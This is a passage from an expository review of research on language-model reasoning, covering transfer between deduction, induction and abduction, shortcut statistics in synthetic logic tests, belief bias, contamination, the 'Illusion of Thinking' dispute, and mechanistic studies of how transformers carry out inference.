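- Induction: "Every vumpus is a brimpus", supported by "Sam is a vumpus" and "Sam is a brimpus".
- Abduction: "Sam is a vumpus", supported by "Every vumpus is a brimpus" and "Sam is a brimpus".

Sheng and colleagues trained T5 networks on one form and tested them on all three. They also tried training on the two forms that were not in the test. These are the results for the network with 780 million parameters:

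| Tested on | Trained on abduction | Trained on deduction | Trained on induction | Trained on the two other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | 100% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 55.7% |
| Deduction | 32.3% | 100% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| Induction | 10.7% | 40.8% | 100% | 70.0% |

A network with 3 billion parameters transferred somewhat more, scoring 20.0% on abduction after training on deduction. Sheng and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned particular patterns but not how the forms are related.

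The three forms may measure separate abilities, but the low scores have another explanation. A network trained on deduction has learned to support "Sam is a vumpus" with a rule whose conclusion is that something is a vumpus. The abductive answer requires a rule whose premise is that something is a vumpus, and using such a rule as support would be a fallacy in deduction. The network had no information that the standard of support had changed.

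Training on both of the other forms helped the smaller network a great deal, perhaps partly because this doubled the number of training questions. It did not always help the larger network, which scored 67% on deduction after training on abduction alone but 53% after training on both abduction and induction.

The labels are not entirely accurate here either. In Sheng and colleagues' sample deduction, "Sam is bright" and "Sam is a vumpus" support "Sam is a bright vumpus". This is valid, but it only joins two facts, whereas their own definition of deduction requires applying a general rule. If many of the deductive questions are like this, they would give a network little practice with rules that it could use in abduction.

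Sheng and colleagues also made 500 questions of each form in ordinary vocabulary. GPT-3.5 drafted most of them, people corrected them, and the distractors came from Wikipedia. The trained T5 was substantially less accurate on these questions, even those of the form it was trained on. The texts were about four times as long as the synthetic ones, so the new vocabulary was not the only difficulty.

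GPT-3.5, which had no such training, did better on the ordinary questions than on those with invented names. Sheng and colleagues suggest that it could use common sense on the ordinary ones. It may also have had an advantage on questions it had helped generate.

GPT-4's 12% on abduction comes from the synthetic questions. Picking sentences by their similarity to the statement scored about 17% across all the synthetic questions. When Sheng and colleagues asked models to name the form of reasoning they were using, the GPT models mostly answered "deduction", so they may have attempted a proof where none existed. A worked example of abduction changed the scores little, so if the models were making this mistake, one example was not enough to correct it.

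### Training on one form to improve another

Other researchers have trained larger models on one form and looked for improvements elsewhere. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, took their questions from *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025). For that paper, Hu and colleagues trained separate models on deduction, induction and abduction, then merged them. Cao and colleagues object that a merged model does not show what each form contributed, so they kept the models separate.

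Each form of reasoning is tested with one task. The deductive task is satisfiability, in which the model finds true-or-false values that make a set of formulas hold. In the inductive task, the model continues a number sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, then repeat, so the next number is 106. In the abductive task, the model is given rules and a list of known letters, and must identify which of several goals it can reach from them.

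Cao and colleagues found that the original abductive questions had a shortcut. In one question, the goals are LI, KM and NK. The rules include "if M or L, then LI", but neither KM nor NK appears in any rule. The expected answer is that only LI can be reached. A model could get this right by checking which goals appear in the rules, without working backwards. Its score would be poor evidence of abduction, and training on such questions might teach it little more than how to look for goals in the rules.

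Cao and colleagues rewrote the task so that the model also has to find which values of the known letters would make a goal true. The new answers may also be flawed. In the printed example, the rule for goal B is "if M or L, then B", but one accepted solution makes both M and L false. That solution is consistent with B but gives no reason to expect it.

They then trained two student models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on solutions written by two larger teacher models. For each form of reasoning, there were 16 combinations of student, teacher and training method. Training on deduction improved induction and abduction in nine combinations each. Training on abduction improved deduction in four and induction in five. The results of training on induction fell between these two.

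The solutions used for abduction were worse than those used for the other two forms. Cao and colleagues did not remove solutions with wrong answers, and the Llama teacher answered only 16% of the abductive test questions correctly, compared with 33% of the deductive and 55% of the inductive ones. The Qwen teacher got 74% of the abductive questions right, but nearly half of its abductive solutions were empty or meaningless and had to be thrown out. These weaker solutions probably explain part of abduction's poor transfer, but they can't explain the whole ranking, because deduction transferred better than induction even though the Llama teacher was worse at deduction.

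The same order appeared on five tests in ordinary language, but the differences were small. In the best setting for each form, Qwen3 averaged 70.1% after training on deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction, up from 68.4% before training. Llama averaged 58.7%, 57.6% and 56.8%, up from 55.4%.

Cao and colleagues found it paradoxical that deductive training improved performance on True Detective, the set of mystery stories, more than abductive training did. But in their detailed results, with one training method and the Llama teacher's solutions, Qwen3 scored 47.8% after abductive training and 42.8% after deductive training.

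With only one task per form, the order of transfer may reflect the choice of tasks rather than the forms. Satisfiability problems require backtracking, which is useful practice for many kinds of problem. A deductive task that never required backtracking might transfer less, and a better abductive task might transfer more.

### One ability or several

The conflicting scores could come from separate abilities, or from one ability tested by questions of unequal difficulty. The second possibility makes a prediction that one can check. Suppose each model has a single level of ability θ, each set of questions has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

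P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Then ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, equals θ − b. When one compares two models on the same questions, b cancels out, so the gap between them should be the same on every set, however hard it is. Here are the gaps for three models on the synthetic questions in UniADILR:

| | Abduction | Deduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B, accuracy | 2.8% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
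| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 2.9% | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 11.9% | 55.1% | 73.9% |
| Gap in log-odds, GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Gap in log-odds, GPT-3.5 over LLaMA-2 70B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits well with the idea that all three forms measure a single ability. GPT-4's 12% on abduction is much lower than its other scores, but it is about what one would expect from a generally better model if the abductive questions were much harder. The difference between LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 does not fit, because they were almost equal at deduction and abduction, yet GPT-3.5 was about three times as accurate at induction. At least one factor that affects accuracy on the inductive questions therefore varies separately from the rest. That factor could be skill at induction, but the inductive statements are worded as general rules, which may simply have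 been easier for one model to recognise.

Abe and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse when the rule contradicted common beliefs than when it agreed with them, by 12 points in abduction and 6 in deduction. This shared weakness suggests some common process, although a bias towards familiar statements could affect almost any task in ordinary language.

If there are separate abilities, there are probably not exactly three. GPT-4's scores on the eight deductive datasets in LogiGLUE range from 52% to 97%, and GPT-5.4 scored 21.5% and 99.6% on the two missing-fact tests. Differences this large within a form make its average a poor measure of any one ability. They fit more easily with the idea that the tests vary in difficulty.

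Better evidence supports a division between finding a rule and applying it. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and a Python interpreter the same code for adding numbers in base 8, Python got every sum right and GPT-3.5 got 40% right. Qiu and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 wrote good rules for MiniSCAN and then failed to follow them. *An Incomplete Loop* found only a loose connection between stating the right rule and predicting the right outputs.

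Applying a rule is deduction in Peirce's sense, so these results give some reason to treat deduction as a separate ability, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. They give much less reason to separate induction from abduction, because Cheng and colleagues use "induction" for what Zheng and colleagues call "abduction".

A stronger test would need at least two sets of questions for each form. All the sets would need the same vocabulary, number of steps and answer format, and instructions that define what counts as support or explanation. If the forms are separate abilities, a model's score on one deductive set should predict its score on the other better than it predicts its scores on the inductive and abductive sets.

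## Tests that tell reasoning from pattern matching

Comparing scores on deduction, induction and abduction makes sense only if the scores reflect inference. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network that answered more than 95% of deductive questions correctly at every depth they tested. When a different program generated the same kind of questions, the network did little better than guessing on the deepest ones.

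### One kind of question, written in two ways

Their question set, SimpleLogic, is similar to RuleTaker but simpler. Each question gives some facts about Alice and some rules, then asks whether another statement about her follows. The program picks adjectives such as "happy" and "complicated" at random, so knowing what they mean doesn't help. A question can have up to 120 rules, and proofs have a depth of up to six.

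Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT, the network they planned to train, could do the task. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer applies every rule once. This version answered every question correctly up to depth 10. If a trained copy failed, it could not be because BERT was unable to carry out the right procedure.

They then wrote training and test questions in two ways:

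- Rules first: the program picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow.
- Answers first: the program randomly marks each adjective as true or false of Alice, then writes random facts and rules that fit.

Either method can produce every question in SimpleLogic, so the two tests differ only in how often each question comes up.

| Training questions | Test questions | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
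|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together gave high scores on both. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first program so that statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55%.

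They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. That is a little too strong for the network trained on rules-first questions, which handled short proofs from either program and may have learned part of the procedure. The conclusion fits the other network well, since it got a third of the one-step questions wrong when the program changed. The result also weakens some of the evidence from RuleTaker, because the network that trained on proofs up to depth 3 and succeeded at depth 5 was tested on longer proofs from the same program that generated its shorter ones.

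### Counting the rules

BERT did so well on familiar questions because simple statistics of a text, such as the number of rules, are good predictors of the answer. Suppose that the only adjectives are "kind", "nice" and "smart", that Alice is kind, and that the question is whether she is smart. Six rules with a single condition are possible, such as "kind people are nice" and "smart people are kind". The text implies that Alice is smart if it includes "kind people are smart", or both "kind people are nice" and "nice people are smart". The table counts every possible set of rules.

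| Rules in the text | Possible sets | Sets from which "Alice is smart" follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A system that answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules is right for 48 of the 64 sets, or 75%, without reading what the rules say. This works because deduction is monotonic, so an extra rule can only add conclusions. In the rules-first questions, the share of "true" answers was about 50% when the text had 38 rules and 93% when it had 80.

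An experimenter can remove this clue by discarding questions until, for every number of rules, half the answers are "true". Zhang and colleagues did this for texts with up to 80 rules, and had to generate ten times as many questions. The network trained on the original questions scored 88% on the balanced ones at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it had evidently been using the number of rules. A network trained on balanced questions scored 68% on the answers-first questions at that depth, up from 57%.

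Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Removing several at once quickly becomes impractical. If a share p of the questions with some feature have the answer "true", balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. That keeps a share 2(1 − p) of the questions, so the program has to generate 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many. Among texts with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true", so the factor was about five. For texts that also had an average rule length of about 2.7, the share was 97.5% and the factor was 20. For those that had 58 rules as well, the factor was 56. This method also works only for features that someone has already identified.

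These clues come from logic rather than from careless question writing. The partial-input tests used on bAbI would also miss some of them, because a system can read the whole text and still rely on the text's statistics. A more practical test is to change a question's surface details while keeping its logic.

### Believable and unbelievable premises

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe and reject valid ones whose conclusions they don't, which psychologists call belief bias. Abe and colleagues tested language models for a similar bias by separating questions with a believable rule, such as "All people that had a fun time are smiling", from those with an unbelievable one, such as "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Besides the bias in GPT-4 described earlier, they found a more uneven one in Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

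| Llama 3 70B | Believable | Unbelievable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, no worked examples | 61% | 41% | 57% |
| Deduction, eight worked examples | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Abduction, no worked examples | 45% | 32% | 35% |
| Abduction, eight worked examples | 74% | 73% | 79% |

Worked examples greatly raised its deductive scores but left a gap of 18 points, or 12 of the 66 questions in each group. The gap almost disappeared in abduction, where some bias is easier to defend because a hypothesis that relies on a false rule doesn't explain much. Abe and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, so the models had no room for a chain of thought.

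In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 81 deductive questions whose premises mostly agreed with common sense and rewrote the premises to contradict it. GPT-4, using a chain of thought, got 80 of the originals right but only 67 of the rewritten versions. A strict deductive procedure would have given the same score on both. GPT-4 could usually identify which version of a premise was true in the real world, so a failure to detect the change does not explain its lower score.

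Ordinary subject matter can lead models to make mistakes even when nothing in it is hard to believe. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextHub, which poses the same logical problems in abstract symbols and in passages about subjects such as health, religion and technology. A language model wrote the passages, and another model and five people checked samples of them. The model being tested must answer "true", "false" or "cannot tell". The table gives F1 scores for deduction, with the scores for passages averaged over nine subjects.

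| Difficulty level | GPT-4o, symbols | GPT-4o, passages | Llama 3.1 8B, symbols | Llama 3.1 8B, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 99 | 68 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 92 | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| 4 | 84 | 46 | 45 | 49 |

GPT-4o did far better than the small Llama model on the symbolic problems but no better on the passages. This is odd if the passages only reword the same logic, because the ability to solve the symbolic version should help at least somewhat. GPT-4o may have used background knowledge where it should have used only the premises. The passages may also be ambiguous in ways that limit any model's score, although the checkers found that at least 96% of a sample matched the intended logic.

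Hua and colleagues found that models trained on symbolic problems improved on those but did much worse on passages, while models trained on passages improved on both. Sheng and colleagues' networks, trained on invented names, had also lost accuracy on ordinary vocabulary. Success with abstract symbols is therefore poor evidence that a model will apply the same logic to ordinary text.

### Base nine, shuffled rules and small kiwis

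Wu and colleagues also changed the conventions of familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, someone who understands addition needs only to carry at a different number. For each task, they also asked a simpler question to check that the model had understood the new convention. These are results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, using a chain of thought:

| Task | Usual convention | Altered convention | Check on understanding |
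|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98% | 39% in base 9 | 90% |
| Working out what a Python program does | 74% | 25% if lists start at 1, not 0 | 91% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | 98% | 9% if the compass turns by 180 degrees | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | 88% | 54% if knights and bishops swap places | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% if the rule about numbers changes | 96% |

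The chess score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 generally lost accuracy too. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, as one would expect if it relied partly on sums in its training data.

But after 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score rose from 39% to 88% in base 9 and from 60% to almost 100% in base 8, so it had not simply memorised a table of sums. When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 in base 9 a year later, it scored 70%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the version of the model or the instructions. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, in different proportions.

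*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adapted SimpleLogic to test whether the order of the rules affects models. Every statement in its questions was provable, and a model got credit only for a completely valid proof. With 12 rules and no distractors, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order the proof used them. Its success rate fell to between 76% and 84.5% when the rules were rearranged, depending on the new order. PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to 57.5% when the order was reversed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less.

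The most common mistake was to state a fact that was neither given nor proved. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a tendency to use the rules in the order they appear. When the next rule did not yet apply, the model sometimes made up the fact it needed. This pattern is more specific than a general loss of accuracy, and it fits the earlier finding that GPT-3 failed on PrOntoQA when the rules came in reverse. Chen and colleagues cited studies in which people also preferred certain orders but were less affected by other orders on simple problems, though they did not test people on their own problems.

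Reordering the sentences in 220 school mathematics problems lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 94% to 85%. This drop probably overstates the usual effect of reordering, because the researchers tried one order after another until a model failed, then used that order if it kept the answer the same.

Adding an irrelevant clause had a larger effect. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added such clauses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

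Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Models generally did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to turn certain kinds of statement into certain operations, because school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. That would explain why two very different models made the same mistake.

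### Test questions in the training data

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions may be in later models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated score can reflect memorized answers, and the model may also reproduce convincing steps from a memorized solution.

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for contamination by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems fell in the upper half of the scores on the new versions, as contamination would cause. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, so the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

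GSM-Symbolic interprets the variation in scores between its 50 sets of new question versions, which was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, as a sign of fragile reasoning. Chance could produce a spread that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score on a set would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18. The spread therefore doesn't show that the model's mistakes come from pattern matching.

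Comparing models' scores on successive editions of an annual exam can also help detect contamination. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while human contestants did better. The 2024 questions may therefore have been in the models' training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the contestants were different people in the two years.

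If test questions are newly generated, a model can't have memorized their answers, but it can still rely on familiar templates or statistical clues. SimpleLogic contained such clues even though every test question was new to BERT. Changing a convention, such as the number base in arithmetic, makes a stronger test because a remembered answer will usually be wrong. Some doubt remains because a model may have learned the changed convention from text, which is common for base 8 and also exists for base 9.

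New questions may be harder than the old ones, in which case a drop in accuracy isn't evidence of contamination. They may also have no correct answer, as happened in the best-known dispute about tests of this kind.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published their paper in June 2025. To avoid contaminated exams and control difficulty precisely, they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

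The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time and began to fail at about eight. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following an algorithm should be easier than discovering one. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

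The results also differed between puzzles in a way that difficulty didn't easily explain. In River Crossing, pairs made up of a client and an agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples.

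Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The paper pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. This objection is decisive for those puzzles, but not for the failures on smaller ones.

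Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because the list of moves was too long, not because they couldn't solve the puzzle. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models deliberately end their answers before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in most of a small number of trials. They could therefore state the general solution, but they may have memorized it, because Tower of Hanoi programs are common in textbooks.

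Later experiments tested whether limits on answer length explained the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks, often moving them back and forth without breaking any rules. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so the paper does not treat it as the main cause of failure.

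When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle has a simple solution, in which one pair ferries the others across one pair at a time, whereas the smaller ones leave few safe moves and require search. So models don't necessarily fail when a solution is long, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

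The Tower of Hanoi failures were therefore real, at least for the models of 2025, but they don't show that the models lacked the procedure. A model that made each move with 99% accuracy and couldn't recover from mistakes would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks and 8% of the time with eight, which looks like a collapse. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, as we would expect if the models already knew it but failed to carry it out. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks but after more than 100 with ten, so its error rate would have had to rise with the size of the puzzle.

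### Missing procedures and slips

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that results like theirs show sophisticated pattern matching rather than logical reasoning. The case for this view is that a model whose answers change with the believability or order of the premises is not following a logical procedure, or at least not only that. The argument is strongest when a model has what it needs to solve a problem and still fails. GPT-4 could count in base 9 but could not reliably add in it, and models still used an irrelevant number after being shown solved versions of the same problem.

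One objection is that people would also fail this standard. They show belief bias, and most would make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves for eight disks, yet nobody concludes that they cannot deduce. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows how to do, from performance, what they manage on a particular occasion. Wu and colleagues suggested that people have the competence to adapt to unfamiliar conventions but may need more time. If we make the same allowance for GPT-4, its improvement in base 9 after 16 examples is evidence of competence.

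The type of error matters, though both arguments treat all errors alike. Slips should vary from one attempt to the next, so a model can correct many of them by trying several times and taking the most common answer. But two models made the same mistake of subtracting the small kiwis and gave the same wrong number, and voting among their attempts might only have confirmed it. Belief bias also pushes answers in a predictable direction, in people as well as machines. It means that something else can override a deductive procedure, but it doesn't prove that either people or machines lack one.

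Most of the scores for altered conventions, premise order and irrelevant clauses come from models of 2023 and 2024, and models have since improved a great deal on newly generated questions. In 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on the new Prolog questions and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, where remembered answers could not help much. These results make it hard to maintain that language models in general only match new questions to old ones. They don't show whether the same models would ignore the irrelevant clause about small kiwis, because a model can follow long chains of rules and still misjudge which statements belong in them.

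## Evidence from inside networks and from their written reasoning

Two networks can get the same score on a test by using different procedures. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, demonstrated this with patterns of arbitrary tokens. With words in place of the tokens, two of the questions might read:

- lamp fork lamp, tree coin → tree
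- lamp fork fork, tree coin → coin

In the first question, the third word of the example repeats the first word, a pattern that Li and Webb call ABA. In the second question, the third word repeats the second word (ABB). The network has to complete the new triple with the same pattern as the example.

Li and Webb trained one network on these two patterns and another on ten longer ones, both with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. When each network first reached 95% accuracy on new questions, they altered its internal state at the last word of the example to resemble the state for a different pattern. If the network relied on a representation of the pattern, its answer should have switched to the one the other pattern would give. The answer switched 95% of the time in the network trained on ten patterns but only 5% in the network trained on two. The network trained on two patterns developed such a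 representation only after much more training.

In another experiment, half the words appeared only in the A role during training and the other half only in the B role. A network could then take a shortcut and identify the pattern by checking which half the third word belonged to, without comparing it with the first two. All the networks trained this way scored close to 100% on new questions of the same kind, but the intervention switched almost none of their answers. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network might store the pattern in a form the intervention misses. Li and Webb therefore also tested the networks with the words' roles reversed. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies did well, so only some depended on this shortcut.

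### Reading activations and changing them

Most networks in these studies are transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's.

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe outputs "yes" when w·x + b is greater than zero, where x is the list of activations and the probe learns w and b from examples. To find out whether a network represents a bicycle as wet, a researcher could collect its activations for thousands of texts, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

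A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the label. If the bicycle is wet in exactly the texts that mention it twice, a probe could succeed by detecting the repetition.

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and record how the answer changes. Suppose one text puts the bicycle in the rain and another puts a bench there. If copying some activations from the first text into the second changes the answer about the bicycle from "cannot tell" to "yes", the answer depends on something in those activations. Researchers also turn components off, but this is a cruder test, since accuracy may fall simply because the network needs the component to read the text. They usually compare the effect with that of turning off other,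 randomly chosen components.

### Finding a path backwards

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used both methods on a network that finds paths through trees. They adapted the task from PrOntoQA, in which models often took valid steps in the wrong direction. Each tree has 16 nodes, each with up to two children. The network reads a list of links, a goal and the root, then writes the path from the root to the goal.

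Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 3→6, the root is 1 and the goal is 5. Starting at the root means choosing between 2 and 3 without knowing which leads to the goal. Starting from the goal avoids the choice, because no node has more than one parent. The parent of 5 is 2, and the parent of 2 is 1, so the first step from the root must be to 2.

The network had only six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It had to choose each node without writing any intermediate steps, and Brinkmann and colleagues found that it did so by working backwards:

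1. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal to the position where the network will write the next node.
2. Each of the other five layers can then climb one link from the goal towards the root.

Probing confirmed the first step. The probe's F1 score for predicting a link from the activations of the link's lower node was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

For the second step, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output for a different tree. They chose trees in which, by their account, the head should reach the same node, so the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network performed almost as well as before. The test is demanding because it requires predicting which changes will be harmless as well as which will do damage.

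On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores these partial paths at tokens whose own information it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. This general procedure works up to a certain path length. Beyond that, the network uses a heuristic based on the shape of the tree, favouring children that have children of their own. Training succeeded for this network, whereas it had failed for BERT on SimpleLogic.

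Networks do not always use inference on tasks that seem to require it. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a network that learned the order of neighbouring items perfectly but could not work out the order of items further apart. The network relied on attention heads that find an earlier appearance of a token and copy what came next. Researchers call these "induction heads", although this copying is not induction in Peirce's sense.

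### Two-step facts after very long training

The question in the tree task contains all the necessary facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether a transformer can combine facts it has memorised. For example, a network that has memorised that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in".

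Researchers trained a network on facts about 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts for each. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus many two-step statements that combined facts from a group containing 95% of them. The other 5% never appeared in two-step statements. After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of the training data right but had not yet scored above 9.2% on new combinations of facts from the larger group. It reached almost 100% on them after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On combinations of facts from the smaller group, the network still scored zero after 2 million steps.

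Wang and colleagues explained both results by tracing which activations affected the answer. The lower layers retrieve Michelle from the first fact, and the upper layers retrieve her year of birth. A fact needed for the second step must therefore be stored in the upper layers. Nothing in training pushed the network to store a fact there unless it appeared as the second step of some statement, and the facts in the smaller group never did.

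The delay probably has to do with how much the network must store. A network that memorised everything would have to store 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step statements. A network that looks up one fact after another needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network memorises first during training and slowly shifts to looking facts up, which requires less storage. The change came sooner when they penalised large parameters more heavily, as would be expected if they are right.

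Another network learned to compare two entities, for instance by age. It also needed very long training, but it could then compare entities using facts that it had been shown only separately. It looks up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. Composition and comparison are both deductions from two facts, but only comparison carried over to facts that had not been combined in training, because of where the facts were stored in the network.

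### Logic and abstract patterns in large models

Large language models are harder to analyze, but researchers have found similar components in them. *A Implies B* (2024) examines how models with up to 27 billion parameters solve a short problem in propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "and" and "if". It looks for separate groups of components that retrieve the relevant statements, process them and produce the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four interlocking mechanisms. In one, the model keeps returning to the stated facts after first reading them, even in its late layers on two-step problems.

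*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads involved in multi-step deduction. Turning these heads off lowered accuracy on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter much more than turning off random heads. The same happened on MMLU, a broad exam that largely tests factual knowledge, which makes it less likely that the heads serve only deduction.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the ABA and ABB patterns in 13 open models. They compared examples such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp". The last word is the same in both, but it plays the A role in the first and the B role in the second. If copying the activations at that word from one example to the other changes the answer, the cause must be the word's role and not the word itself. They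 found three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
3. Heads in the late layers find the word that has this role in the new triple.

Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of these problems after seeing two examples. When Yang and colleagues turned off the heads for any one stage, the probability the model gave to the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control tests, they had to turn off nearly all the heads to get the same effect. All nine models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families had the three stages. The four older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no clear evidence of the first stage.

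Yang and colleagues concluded that reasoning in these models depends on structured mechanisms rather than simple statistical approximation. The evidence for this task is strong. A classifier trained on one set of words recognised the pattern in entirely different words more than 98% of the time. The activations also kept some information about which words were used, so the representations were not completely abstract.

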